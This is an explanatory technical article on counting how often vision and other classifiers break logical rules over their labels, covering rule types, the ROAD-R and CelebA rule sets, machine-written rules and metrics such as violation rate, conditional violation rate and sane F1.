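# Measuring how often vision models break known rules, and why accuracy does not show it

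## Predictions, rules and violations

A vision model is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image or a video frame and outputs labels for what it shows. Some combinations of labels cannot be true, but a model may still output them. For example, a model for road scenes may label one traffic light as both red and green. Researchers write logical rules that exclude such combinations, run the model on many images and count how often its output breaks a rule. The usual accuracy scores do not include this count.

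*Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example in which the video model I3D labels a traffic light in a street scene as red, then labels it both red and green one frame later. We can tell from the labels alone, without seeing the street, that the second output is wrong.

### What a model outputs

The model gives each label a score between 0 and 1. The user picks a threshold, often 0.5, and every label that scores above it counts as predicted. I3D has 41 labels in this setting, which cover agents (pedestrian, bus), actions (brake, turn left) and locations (pavement, junction). Suppose a light scores 0.81 for red and 0.57 for green. At a threshold of 0.5 the model predicts both colours, and at 0.6 it predicts only red. The same scores can therefore produce a contradiction at one threshold and not at another.

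The labels that the model leaves out also matter, because a rule may require one of them. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), whose *ROAD-R* dataset combines driving videos with written rules, therefore define a prediction as a list of every label, each marked positive or negative.

In single-label classification, the model assigns one label to an image with one dominant object, so no second label can contradict the first. *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines multi-label classification as giving a yes or a no to each label, and several labels may hold at once. With 41 labels there are 2<sup>41</sup> possible predictions, about 2.2 trillion, and many of them make no sense.

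Object detectors also predict location, outputting a variable number of boxes that each have a position and a class (*Federated Learning for Object Detection*, 2026). Two of these boxes can contradict each other. For example, the chess detector that Govind and Arandjelović trained in *Chess Position Recognition using Faster R-CNN* (2026) removes overlapping boxes only when they have the same class, so one piece can have a box for a king and another for a queen. Road-scene models combine detection with multi-label classification by drawing boxes and giving each one a set of labels.

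### Kinds of rules

A rule, or constraint, is a logical statement about labels or objects that every prediction should satisfy. The simplest rules concern the labels of a single image or box.

An exclusion rule forbids two labels from holding together, such as red and green. Under an implication rule, one label requires another. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, a survey by Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), gives an example from CIFAR-100, an image dataset that groups its classes into broader ones. If a model labels something a shark, it must also label it a fish. An implication can also require at least one of several labels. In ROAD-R, anything that is crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. An exhaustiveness rule requires at least one label from a group, such as at least one agent label for every road-scene box.

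Other rules reach beyond a single box:

- A counting rule limits how many objects of a class there may be. A chess position has one king and at most eight pawns per colour.
- A position rule concerns where things are. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, give the examples that road users usually do not fly and that a person on top of a bike is usually a cyclist.
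- A rule across frames concerns time. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, noticed that detectors would find a car in one frame, lose it in the next and find it again in the third. Cars do not do this, so a short piece of code can flag it.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda, 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which admit no exception, from soft rules, which are statistical regularities. The word "usually" makes the position rules soft. A prediction that breaks a hard rule must contain a mistake, but one that breaks a soft rule may correctly describe an unusual scene. Zhu and colleagues' example of a useful regularity is that a board in a snowy scene is probably a snowboard, and a board in a street is probably a skateboard. This is a soft rule, because someone may carry a skateboard through the snow.

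A single rule book can contain both hard rules and rules with exceptions. In chess, a player can never have more than one king, but can have more than one queen after promoting a pawn. Govind and Arandjelović treat both limits as hard, which is safe on their data because the test positions contain no promotions. The ROAD-R team left out the rule that pedestrians should cross at crossings, because pedestrians often cross elsewhere.

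### From rules to a list of clauses

Rules are easier to check by machine when they all have the same form. An implication "if A, then B" fails only when A holds and B does not, so it is equivalent to "not A, or B". An exclusion "not both A and B" becomes "not A, or not B". Logicians call a set of alternatives joined by "or" a clause.

| Kind of rule | In words | As a clause |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | A light is not both red and green | not red, or not green |
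| Implication | A shark is a fish | not shark, or fish |
| Implication with a choice | Only pedestrians and cyclists cross | not crossing, or pedestrian, or cyclist |
| Exhaustiveness | Every box has an agent | pedestrian, or car, or cyclist, or any of seven other agents |

More complicated rules can be split into several clauses. Giunchiglia and colleagues give the formula (¬A ∧ B) ∨ C, where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". It allows a prediction if C holds, or if B holds without A. Distributing the "or" over the "and" gives two clauses, "not A, or C" and "B, or C", and both must hold. Every formula in this type of logic can be rewritten this way, so a whole rule set becomes one list of clauses joined by "and". This form is called conjunctive normal form (CNF), and many automatic solvers expect it as input.

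A program then checks each clause in the list for at least one alternative that the prediction satisfies. If it finds none, the prediction breaks that clause. The program needs the model's output and the rules, but not the correct answers.

A model that never predicts "shark" always satisfies the rule "not shark, or fish", whatever it predicts about fish. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and a model that predicts very few labels often satisfies rules this way.

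Counting rules can be written in this form, but they can require many clauses. "At most one white king" on 64 squares needs a clause for each pair of squares, or 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 clauses. "At most eight white pawns" needs one for each set of nine squares, which is more than 27 billion. In practice, a program counts the pawns instead. Position rules need extra vocabulary. Schwalbe and colleagues write "heads and limbs belong to a person" as a rule that if a pixel shows a body part, then some pixel close by must belong to a person. They have to define "close by" before anyone can check the rule.

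### Violations and errors

A prediction is admissible if it satisfies every rule in the rule set. Otherwise it contains a violation. An error is a difference between the prediction and the truth. Delplanque and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an example from outside vision, in which two models have to name Alice's husband. One names the father of her child and the other names her brother. Both answers are wrong, but only the second breaks the rule that siblings do not marry.

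*VisualOverload* (2025), a test of models that answer questions about crowded pictures, pairs each yes-or-no question with its opposite, such as "Is it day?" and "Is it night?". If a model answers yes to the first and no to the second for a night scene, its answers are consistent but both are wrong.

If the true labels satisfy the rules, then a fully correct prediction does too, so every prediction that breaks a rule contains at least one error. *Seeking in Space* (2026), which tests vision-language models on linked questions about distance and viewpoint, accordingly treats inconsistency as a sign of error. This inference holds only where the rules and the accuracy score cover the same outputs. *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning* (2026) checks physical claims in a model's chain of reasoning and scores the final answer separately, so a model can give the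 correct answer even when its reasoning breaks the rules.

### Accuracy in plain words

Suppose a model can assign any of five labels to a picture of a red traffic light: traffic light, red, amber, green and pedestrian. The correct set is {traffic light, red}. Two rules apply: a light cannot be both red and green, and only a traffic light can be red. Here are four possible predictions.

| Prediction | Correct label decisions | F1 | Exactly right | Admissible |
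|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic light, red | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| traffic light, green | 3 of 5 | 0.50 | no | yes |
| traffic light, red, green | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | no | no |
| red | 4 of 5 | 0.67 | no | no |

Label accuracy is the share of individual label decisions that are correct, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Exact match is the share of predictions with every label correct, here one in four. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of predicted labels that are right, and recall, the share of true labels that the model found. It is low if either one is low.

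The second row has the lowest label accuracy and F1 of the four, but it breaks no rule. It is arguably also the most dangerous, since a car that relied on it would drive through a red light.

The gap between label accuracy and exact match widens with more labels, because most labels are absent from most images and a model gets credit for each correct "no". The same gap appears outside vision. *Based on Data Balancing and Model Improvement for Multi-Label Sentiment Classification* (2025) reports a text model with a label accuracy of about 0.966 and an exact match of around 0.31. The better measure depends on the use. *DisCTI* (2026), which describes a system that routes cyber threat reports to the relevant industries, prefers label accuracy because recipients act on each routing decision separately. Exact match has the opposite weakness to label accuracy. It penalises a partly correct answer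 as heavily as a totally wrong one, as *Exploring label correlations using decision templates for ensemble of classifier chains* (2026) points out.

The standard measure for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which also takes the boxes into account. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes how to compute it. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a true box by more than a set amount. For each class, the evaluator ranks the predicted boxes by confidence and computes precision and recall at each position in the ranking. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for that class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. Suppose an image contains two traffic lights and the model outputs three boxes for that class, of which the first and third in the ranking are correct.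 Precision is 1/1 at the first correct box and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is the mean of the two, about 0.83. For video, researchers often compute the score frame by frame and call it f-mAP.

A high mAP does not mean the whole scene is right. Govind and Arandjelović's piece detector reaches an mAP of 90.14% on synthetic chess images, while their complete system gets 76.61% of the positions exactly right, or 96.49% if one wrong square is allowed.

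### Where the concern came from

Researchers were putting written knowledge into neural networks before deep learning. In 1989 Jude Shavlik and Geoffrey Towell presented KBANN, which turned if-then rules into the wiring of a network. Supporting facts became input units, intermediate conclusions became hidden units and final conclusions became outputs. The rules of that period ran from input to output, such as "anything with these features belongs to this class". In their 2022 survey, Giunchiglia and colleagues suggest that this was because engineers still built many classifiers by hand and so had such rules available.

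Later work moved to rules about the outputs alone. In 2014 Jia Deng and colleagues introduced graphs that encode both implications (a shark is a fish) and exclusions (a shark is not a trout), and built an image classifier that always obeyed these rules. Others wrote the rules into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The semantic loss of 2018 grows with the negative logarithm of the probability that labels drawn at random from the model's scores satisfy the rules. Suppose a rule forbids labelling something both red and green, and the model scores red at 0.9 and green at 0.6. The chance of drawing both is 0.54, which leaves a 0.46 chance of satisfying the rule, so the penalty is −ln 0.46, or about 0.78. Training with this loss encourages a model to obey the rules but does not guarantee that it will.

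The survey lists three motives for this work: better performance, learning from less data, and guaranteed compliance. Work on class hierarchies normally included guaranteed compliance among its goals. With richer rules, according to the ROAD-R paper, researchers mostly used the knowledge to raise performance, "curiously neglecting the problem of guaranteeing their satisfaction". Giunchiglia and colleagues blame a development process in which a good score is often the only requirement, and they want developers to write the rules down before collecting any data.

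The ROAD-R paper had already published both accuracy and a compliance figure when Delplanque and colleagues claimed in 2026 that current benchmarks do not report the two together. Their claim is therefore too broad for vision as a whole, but it fits the standard multi-label image benchmarks better. According to Zhu and colleagues, the most common measures there are average precision per label and its mean over all labels, and neither involves a rule.

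## Writing a rule set and testing it against the labels

A violation count depends on which rules someone chose to check. ROAD-R shows how a team can choose them. Its rules apply to an existing driving dataset, ROAD, which consists of 22 videos of about eight minutes each. Annotators had already drawn boxes around the road users and traffic lights and given each box some of the 41 labels. Giunchiglia and colleagues then added the rules in three steps:

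1. They wrote candidate rules by hand.
2. They removed rules that followed from other rules.
3. They kept only the rules that every labelled box in the dataset satisfied.

This left 243 rules.

| Kind of rule | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 214 | A bus is not a pedestrian |
| Implication | 27 | Anything that pushes an object is a pedestrian |
| Exhaustiveness | 2 | Every box has an agent |

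The 41 labels form 820 pairs, so the rules exclude about a quarter of all pairs. Together, the rules allow 4,985,868 of the 2<sup>41</sup> possible label sets. A program that tossed a coin for each label would produce an allowed set about once in 441,000 tries. The team considers the work of writing the rules negligible compared with labelling the videos, and suggests that annotators could use such rules to catch mistakes as they go.

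The second step missed some redundant rules. For example, the published list includes "a car cannot signal red", which three other rules on the list already imply: only the two kinds of traffic light can be red, and a car is neither kind. The extra rule does not change which predictions are admissible, but it changes how many rules a bad prediction breaks. If a model labels a box as car and red but as neither kind of traffic light, the prediction breaks two rules instead of one.

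The English explanations in the list also sometimes differ from the formulas. According to one explanation, a pedestrian "can only push objects, move away, etc.", but the formula requires every pedestrian to have at least one of several specified actions. Other rules exclude the actions that pedestrians cannot perform. Anyone who reuses a rule set should read the formulas, because the program checks only those.

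### A true rule that the labels broke

The third step ensures that every violation points to an error, but it can also remove a correct rule. The team had a rule that nothing can move both towards and away from the camera car. Annotators had given some boxes both labels by mistake, so the team dropped the rule to keep the rule set consistent with the existing dataset. ROAD has a third movement label, "move", for motion across the flow of traffic. The final list forbids combining "move" with either "towards" or "away", but it allows "towards" with "away", so a model can output that impossible combination without breaking a rule.

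This test becomes harder to pass as a dataset grows. Suppose a rule is true, but each relevant box has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a labelling mistake that breaks it. If the mistakes are independent, the rule has a 37% chance of passing on 1,000 relevant boxes (0.999<sup>1000</sup>) and almost none on 10,000. With a larger dataset, the test gives better evidence against false rules but also rejects more true ones.

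### Why a rule holds

Rules can pass the test for different reasons. A bus is not a pedestrian by definition, so that rule holds for any video. The ROAD-R list also includes "a cyclist cannot brake". Real cyclists can brake, but ROAD defines its "brake" label as slowing down with brake lights lit, so the rule describes how annotators used the label. Another rule is that a red light cannot also be amber. British traffic lights show red and amber together just before they turn green, so this rule fits ROAD's labels but not all traffic lights. Rules like the last two work for checking predictions against ROAD, but an auditor should check them again before using them on another dataset.

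Rules about how people ought to behave can count correct detections as violations. If ROAD-R had included the rule that pedestrians cross at crossings, a model would violate it by correctly detecting someone crossing in the middle of the road, even though a car needs to detect that person. Giunchiglia and colleagues point out that such rules would need a richer logic, with modal operators to separate what ought to happen from what does happen, but they chose the simpler logic.

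Rules with exceptions are useful for finding unusual scenes. In *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) train a system to detect images and videos that break a given rule. One of their rules is that if a video shows a baby, the baby is in front of an adult who is watching it. A video that breaks this rule may show a baby alone, which is worth reporting.

### Contradictions in CelebA

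CelebA is a dataset of about 200,000 face images, each with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "bald", "mustache" and "male". Its creators did not check whether the attributes of each image were consistent with each other. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *LogicNet*, checked later and found:

- 1,503 images marked both "bald" and "receding hairline"
- 235 images marked both "mustache" and "no beard"
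- 139 images marked neither "male" nor "no beard", which describes a bearded woman

Some of these are not contradictions in ordinary English. Many people would say a man with only a mustache has no beard, but Wu and colleagues count this as a contradiction because CelebA's labels generally treat a mustache as a kind of beard. Someone could also regard baldness as the last stage of a receding hairline. CelebA has no definitive guide to what its attributes mean, so some of the 1,738 images in the first two groups may reflect different uses of a word rather than careless labelling.

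Some of the team's rules concern what a photograph can show. For example, the team says a model should not predict both baldness and a hat, because a hat hides the part of the head needed to judge baldness. Since a bald man can wear a hat, the rule holds for the evidence in an image but would be wrong as a rule about people.

A team that designs its labels and rules together can avoid some of these problems. FH37K, an earlier facial-hair dataset from the same group, sorts beards by area into clean-shaven, chin area, side to side, and "information not visible". The last option means that every face fits one of the labels, even if a scarf covers the chin, so an exhaustiveness rule can hold without exceptions.

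The ROAD-R team dropped a rule that the labels contradicted, but Wu and colleagues changed the labels instead. In their corrected version, CelebA-logic, the validation and test labels satisfy all the rules they consider strong. They left the training labels unchecked to test whether a model can learn to be consistent from inconsistent data. To correct the validation and test labels, they reused facial-hair labels from FH37K, and two annotators marked bangs, receding hairlines and "male" again on every image. A third annotator then marked 1,000 random samples, and people still disagreed about a fair number of the new labels. The estimated consistency was 88.73%, the average of the agreement on attributes marked present and the agreement on those marked absent.

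In 63,557 images (31.8% of the dataset), at least one label differs from the original. The team started from labels that an earlier project had partly cleaned, so this figure probably includes some of that project's changes. The three groups above contain at most 1,877 images, or about 3% of the number that changed. Most of the changed images had none of these three contradictions, so rules find only some of the mistakes in a dataset.

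### The rule about women and beards

Wu and colleagues sort the relationships between attributes into strong, weak, and independent or ambiguous, based on their own knowledge. They use only the strong ones as rules. However, they define a strong relationship as "impossible in most cases", which allows exceptions. For example, CelebA-logic enforces "someone who is not male has no beard" as a hard rule, but some women have beards, so it is a soft rule by the definitions used here.

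All the corrected test labels satisfy the rule because the team enforced it, so they are not evidence that the rule is true. If the original images included a bearded woman, the correction must have changed her labels or left her out. A model that correctly describes a bearded woman in a new photograph will still violate the rule.

The way CelebA names its attributes causes a second problem. As a clause, the rule is "male, or no beard". If a model scores both attributes below the threshold, it predicts neither and breaks the rule. The low scores may reflect uncertainty about both labels rather than evidence of a beard, but the check counts them the same way as a confident prediction of a bearded woman.

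### Sorting hard rules from soft ones

Nobody can think through hundreds of rules with equal care. Delplanque and colleagues propose using the data to sort them into hard and soft rules. For each rule, they take the cases where the "if" part holds and the data shows whether the "then" part is true. The rule's contradiction rate is the share of these cases that contradict it. A rule with a rate of zero counts as hard and any other rule counts as soft, unless the user overrides this.

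The tests of the method used knowledge graphs (databases of facts about how things are related) and property prices, but not images. The tests on a dataset of family relationships included a deliberately bad rule: if Y is the son of X, then X is the father of Y. Its contradiction rate was 46.7%, because X is often the mother. In a larger knowledge graph, one rule about administrative areas had a rate of 88%, and some rules failed every time. These results show that the method can find bad rules like these.

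It works less well when the labels' violation rate is near zero. On the original CelebA labels, it would class the mustache rule as soft because of 235 images that Wu and colleagues treat as mistakes. It would also class ROAD-R's rule about moving towards and away as soft. Calling these rules soft is better than dropping them, since an audit can still report how often a model breaks them, but soft is the wrong category for a rule with no real exceptions.

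Allowing a small contradiction rate does not solve this. If 1% of cases contradict a rule, their labels could be wrong or the cases could be real exceptions, and the rate is the same either way. Someone has to look at the cases. This is often practical because few cases contradict a good rule. For example, one person could look through the 139 images of apparently bearded women in an afternoon.

A rate of zero can also mislead when there are few cases. A rule that fails 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of showing no exceptions in ten cases.

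### Rules mined from data

Neau, Baloch and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Commonsense Driven Knowledge Refinements for Scene Graph Generation*, find their rules in the training labels automatically. A scene graph describes an image as a list of relations such as "person, riding, horse". Their program looks for three kinds of regularity:

- spatial rules, such as that someone who wears a thing must overlap with it in the image
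- limits on number, such as one driver per vehicle
- logical rules, such as that if A is above B, then B is below A

For the limits on number, the program counts how often more than a given number of subjects share one object. A limit is hard if the training data never exceeds it, and soft if it holds more than 95% of the time. The system enforces both the same way.

One of the hard rules is that only one subject can ride a given object. This is false, since two people can ride one horse. The data probably contains no exception because annotators label only a small part of the relations in each image, as Neau and colleagues note. ROAD-R had the opposite problem, where extra labels removed a true rule.

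The team has two safeguards against bad rules. A rule normally needs at least ten supporting examples, or five if it concerns one specific combination, such as a person wearing glasses. The program also tries each rule on a model's predictions for part of the data, measures its effect on correct and incorrect relations, and discards rules that do not help. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it does not establish that a rule is true, because a false rule can still help if its exceptions are rare. It also makes the rule set depend on the model used for the test, which is a problem for an audit that compares several models and needs rules that do not favour any of them.

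### Rules written by language models

Language models can also write rules. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this on 18 tasks, including ROAD-R. Each model received a plain-English description and the list of labels, and had to translate the description into a logical formula.

Two formulas can look different and still mean the same thing, so the team compared the label sets each formula allows. Precision is the share of the sets allowed by the machine's formula that the human formula also allows. Recall is the share of the sets allowed by the human formula that the machine's formula also allows. The best of the open-weight models they tested, gpt-oss-120b, had an average F1 of 0.786, and the worst had 0.040. More detailed descriptions raised the average F1 over all models from 0.330 to 0.455.

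With the best settings, gpt-oss-120b wrote a formula equivalent to the human one on 16 of the 18 tasks. On ROAD-R, one of the two exceptions, its formula allowed 1.03 times as many label sets as the human one. Two smaller models did not produce a usable formula for ROAD-R. The team also trained a classifier with each formula. On ROAD-R, F1 was about 0.22 with gpt-oss-120b's formula and 0.31 with the human one. The formula may not be the cause of this gap, because F1 also fell by 0.08 on CIFAR-100, where the two formulas were equivalent.

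Recall was generally higher than precision, so the machine-written formulas tended to admit too much. In an audit, such a formula would miss some violations and make the model look better than it is. A formula that admits too little would flag correct predictions. The study also tests only translation, because a person had already decided what the rules were and described them in English.

*LoCo* (2026) describes a system that assigns labels to regions of an image and uses a language model to decide which labels exclude each other. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 Thinking the full list of categories and asked which ones can apply to the same pixel and which cannot. They treated two categories as compatible if the model listed either one under the other, so a pair counts as exclusive only if the model lists neither under the other. This protects against an accidental omission, but the error remains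 if the model is wrong about a pair both times. Asking about pixels is a good choice because it makes clear what the rule applies to. For example, a single traffic light cannot be both red and green, although a street can contain lights of both colors.

Another approach is to restrict what the language model can write. *Physics-Based Benchmarking Metrics for Multimodal Synthetic Images* (2025) uses a language model to write 15 to 35 rules for checking whether a generated image is physically plausible. Each rule must belong to one of ten types, such as a count, a size ratio or a forbidden overlap, and may mention only parts that the object detector can find. These limits ensure that a program can run every rule, but a rule can still be false. That matters because breaking a single "critical" rule caps an image's score at 30.

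In *Think-Verify-Revise* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick proposes one rule at a time about the objects in images of valid and invalid boards. The system measures how well each rule performs and gives the model the earlier rules and their scores before it proposes the next. This is closer to ROAD-R's third step, since disagreeing with the labels can lower a rule's score. It has the same weakness, because wrong labels can lower the score of a correct rule.

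### What a rule set leaves out

No test against the labels can show that a rule set is complete. Giunchiglia and colleagues acknowledge that their 243 rules may be incomplete. They compare writing the rules to writing software requirements, where future users help decide what the system must never do.

An impossible prediction that no rule covers counts as admissible. Adding a rule can raise a model's violation rate but cannot lower it. If all the rules are hard, the violation rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of impossible predictions.

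The missing rules can also change which model looks better. Suppose model A labels 5% of boxes both red and green, model B labels 10% of boxes as moving both towards and away, and neither model's labels contain any other contradiction. Under the ROAD-R rules, A's violation rate is 5% and B's is 0%, so B looks better. Adding the rule that the team dropped raises B's rate to 10%, and A looks better.

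A few rules can greatly change the violation rate. Suppose a model predicts no labels for any box. It breaks both of ROAD-R's exhaustiveness rules and satisfies the other 241, so its violation rate is 100%. Without those two rules, the rate would be 0% for the same output. The six models in the ROAD-R study broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions, but a lower rate for face attributes would not show that road models are less consistent, because the rules differ. To compare two models fairly, an auditor has to check both against the same rules, on the same images.

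## Counting violations

Checking predictions against rules produces a grid, with a row for each prediction, a column for each rule and a mark wherever a prediction breaks a rule. For 100 predicted boxes and ROAD-R's 243 rules, the grid has 24,300 cells. An auditor has to reduce the grid to a few numbers, and the choice of numbers can make the same model look good or bad.

Suppose a road-scene model outputs 100 boxes at a threshold of 0.5:

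- 60 boxes have no label
- 10 are traffic lights marked both red and green
- 15 are traffic lights marked red only
- 5 are traffic lights marked green only
- 10 are cars

Every light box also has the agent label "traffic light". Of the two rules, the agent rule requires at least one agent in every box, and the colour rule forbids red and green together. The 60 empty boxes break the agent rule, the 10 two-coloured lights break the colour rule, and no box breaks both.

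### Four ways to summarise the grid

In the formulas below, n is the number of predictions and m is the number of rules. The value v<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if prediction i breaks rule j, and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Formula | Both rules | Colour rule only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> v<sub>ij</sub> | 70% | 10% |
| Mean violations per prediction | (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> v<sub>ij</sub> | 0.70 | 0.10 |
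| Share of rules broken at least once | (1/m) Σ<sub>j</sub> max<sub>i</sub> v<sub>ij</sub> | 100% | 100% |
| Mean share of rules broken per prediction | (1/nm) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> v<sub>ij</sub> | 35% | 10% |

The violation rate is the most useful of these when a single contradiction makes a prediction unusable. A box that breaks one rule counts the same as a box that breaks forty. The rate also rises with the number of rules. If a prediction had an independent 1% chance of breaking each rule, the violation rate would be 2% with two rules and 91% with 243. Real violations tend to occur together, which slows the rise, but the rate can still reach 100%, and if two models both reach it, the rate cannot show which is worse. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025), which tests programs that generate synthetic tables of data, reports a violation rate above 50% in 13 of 25 combinations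 of model and dataset, and exactly 100% in five.

The mean number of violations per prediction can show an improvement that the violation rate misses. If a new version of a model breaks two rules per prediction instead of four, the mean falls by half while the violation rate stays at 100%. However, a few very bad predictions can dominate the mean. A light marked red, amber and green breaks three exclusion rules, one for each pair of colours. If ten agent labels all exclude each other, a box with all ten breaks 45 rules, so it adds as much to the mean as 45 boxes with one violation each.

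The share of rules broken at least once shows how widely violations are spread across the rule set. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses it for synthetic tables under the name "constraints violation coverage", and the ROAD-R team used it for road scenes. The measure gives a rule with one violation the same weight as a rule with thousands, so it depends heavily on how many predictions the auditor checks. If a model breaks a rule once in 1,000 boxes on average, the rule has about a 10% chance of counting as broken after 100 boxes and is almost certain to count after 10,000. Two models are therefore comparable only if the auditor checks the same number of predictions from each.

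Published definitions of the last measure in the table differ in wording but give the same result. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* takes the share of rules that each sample breaks and averages over samples. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) takes the share of samples that break each rule and averages over rules. Both methods count every violation and divide by the number of samples times the number of rules. Including rules that no prediction breaks lowers this measure. Adding eight of them to the example would reduce it from 35% to 7%.

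These measures can give very different results. On ROAD-R, a model that predicts all 41 labels for every box and a model that predicts none both have a 100% violation rate. Giunchiglia and colleagues calculate that the first breaks 214 rules per prediction (88% of the rule set), while the second breaks two (0.8%).

### Counting only the cases where a rule applies

Seventy of the 100 boxes have neither red nor green, so they satisfy the colour rule vacuously. The 10% violation rate for that rule includes them in its denominator.

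*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting two rates. The global violation rate is the ordinary violation rate. The conditional violation rate divides the same violations by the number of predictions in which the "if" part of a rule holds. A model can lower the global rate by rarely predicting anything that triggers a rule, but this does not by itself lower the conditional rate. Li and colleagues recommend using both because the conditional rate does not show how often violations occur overall.

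The conditional rate depends on the wording of the rule. "If red, then not green" applies to the 25 boxes labeled red, and 10 of them break it, so the rate is 10/25 = 40%. "If green, then not red" applies to the 15 boxes labeled green, and the same 10 break it, so the rate is 10/15 = 67%. The two rules are logically equivalent and both rates are correct, but the first is a share of the red boxes and the second is a share of the green ones. For an exclusion rule, an auditor can avoid choosing between them by dividing by the number of boxes with at least one of the two labels, which gives 10/30 = 33%.

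The "if" part of an exhaustiveness rule is always true, so the agent rule's conditional rate is the same as its global rate, 60%. To combine several rules into one conditional rate, Li and colleagues divide the number of predictions that break any rule by the number for which any rule's "if" part holds. If the rule set includes the agent rule, every box counts in the denominator, and the combined conditional rate is the same as the combined global rate, 70%.

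Li and colleagues measured both rates on language models that classify whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradiction is symmetric, so a model that labels sentence A as contradicting sentence B should also label B as contradicting A. The team built 100,000 pairs of sentences from photo captions and ran each pair in both orders. BERT, a widely used language model, had a global violation rate of 18.6% after training on SNLI, a standard collection of labelled sentence pairs. Its conditional rate was 60.3%, meaning that when it labelled a pair a contradiction in at least one order, it failed to do so in the other about three times in five. The models received only text, so this was not a test of vision.

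The direction of the rule affects the conditional rate here too. For a BERT model trained on more data, the paper reports 10,712 pairs with a contradiction in both orders and 16,091 with one in only one order. The conditional rate is 60% if a contradiction in either order triggers the rule, as the team intended, but it would be 43% if only a contradiction in the first order did.

The two rates can also move in opposite directions. When the team used only 5% of the training data, a second round of training lowered the global rate from 25.3% to 22.1% but raised the conditional rate from 62.4% to 67.1%. The global rate fell because the rule applied less often. Dividing the global rate by the conditional rate shows that the share of pairs in which the model found any contradiction fell from about 41% to 33%.

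When Li and colleagues trained a model to follow the rules, its global rate on the 100,000 pairs was 1.3%, compared with 16.1% for the ordinary model. The conditional rate fell less, from 60% to 24%. By the same calculation, most of the global improvement came from the model finding contradictions in about a fifth as many pairs. The lower count may well be right, since two random captions are usually unrelated, and accuracy on the labelled test sets hardly changed. But Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on the rules alone, with no labelled examples, could learn to answer "neither" every time, which would break no rules.

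A combined rate can hide one rule that a model breaks much more often than the others. In a second test, the team checked four rules about groups of three sentences, and BERT's combined conditional rate was about 15%. One rule was that if A entails B and B contradicts C, then A contradicts C. BERT broke that rule in 49.6% of the cases where it applied. For two of the other rules, the rate was about 9%.

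*NASP-T* (2025), which describes a system for labelling aviation safety reports, computes a violation rate for each rule. If 10% of the reports that the model labels "engine failure" lack the label "emergency landing", the violation rate for that rule is 10%.

Sometimes a rule never applies. No box in the example has the label "pedestrian", so the conditional rate for "if pedestrian, then not car" is 0/0. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015), a paper on checking business process records against rules, describes a measure that is set to 0 in this case. Delplanque and colleagues leave their rates undefined. Leaving the rate undefined is better, because a rate of 0 looks like perfect compliance when there was nothing to test.

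### F1 after discarding inadmissible predictions

None of these measures requires the correct answers. Saha, Saha and Garain (2023), in *VALUED*, a dataset of rendered chess images with a list of rules, propose one that does. They imagine a system that checks each prediction and suppresses it if it breaks a rule. Their "sane F1" is the average F1 of such a system:

sane F1 = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub> × F1<sub>i</sub>

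Here s<sub>i</sub> is 1 if prediction i is admissible and 0 otherwise. An inadmissible prediction scores zero but still counts in n.

To compute this for the 100 boxes, we need to know what they really show. Suppose the 60 empty boxes contain pedestrians, all 30 lights are red, and the cars are cars.

| Boxes | F1 of each | Contribution to sane F1 of each |
|---|---|---|
| 60 empty | 0 | 0 |
| 10 red and green | 0.80 | 0 |
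| 15 red only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 green only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 cars | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average F1 is 0.355 and the sane F1 is 0.275. Suppressing the two-coloured lights accounts for the 0.08 difference. Removing the agent rule would lower the violation rate from 70% to 10% but would not change either F1 score, because an empty prediction already scores zero.

Readers could mistakenly take "discarded" to mean that the 70 inadmissible boxes are removed from the denominator as well. The average over the remaining 30 would then be 0.92, and a model could improve its score by contradicting itself on every hard image.

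Sane F1 also combines accuracy and compliance in one number. A model could score 0.60 with an F1 of 0.60 and no violations, or with an F1 of 0.90 on every image and violations on a third of them. Saha and colleagues therefore report it next to the ordinary F1 and the violation rate. Sane F1 also assumes that a suppressed prediction is worth nothing, which is too harsh if the system can take another picture or ask a person.

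### Comparing a model with random guessing

Some rules are easier to break by chance than others. A random chess board almost always has the wrong number of kings, but it less often has two kings on neighbouring squares. To adjust for this, Saha and colleagues divide how often a model breaks a rule by how often a random guesser does, where the guesser picks every possible board with equal probability. A ratio of 1 means the model does no better than guessing.

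Suppose the only labels for the 100 boxes are traffic light, car, red and green, and the guesser tosses a coin for each label. It predicts neither agent in a quarter of the boxes on average, and both colours equally often. Dividing the model's violation rate by the guesser's gives 0.60/0.25 = 2.4 for the agent rule and 0.10/0.25 = 0.4 for the colour rule, so the model does worse than guessing on the agent rule and better on the colour rule.

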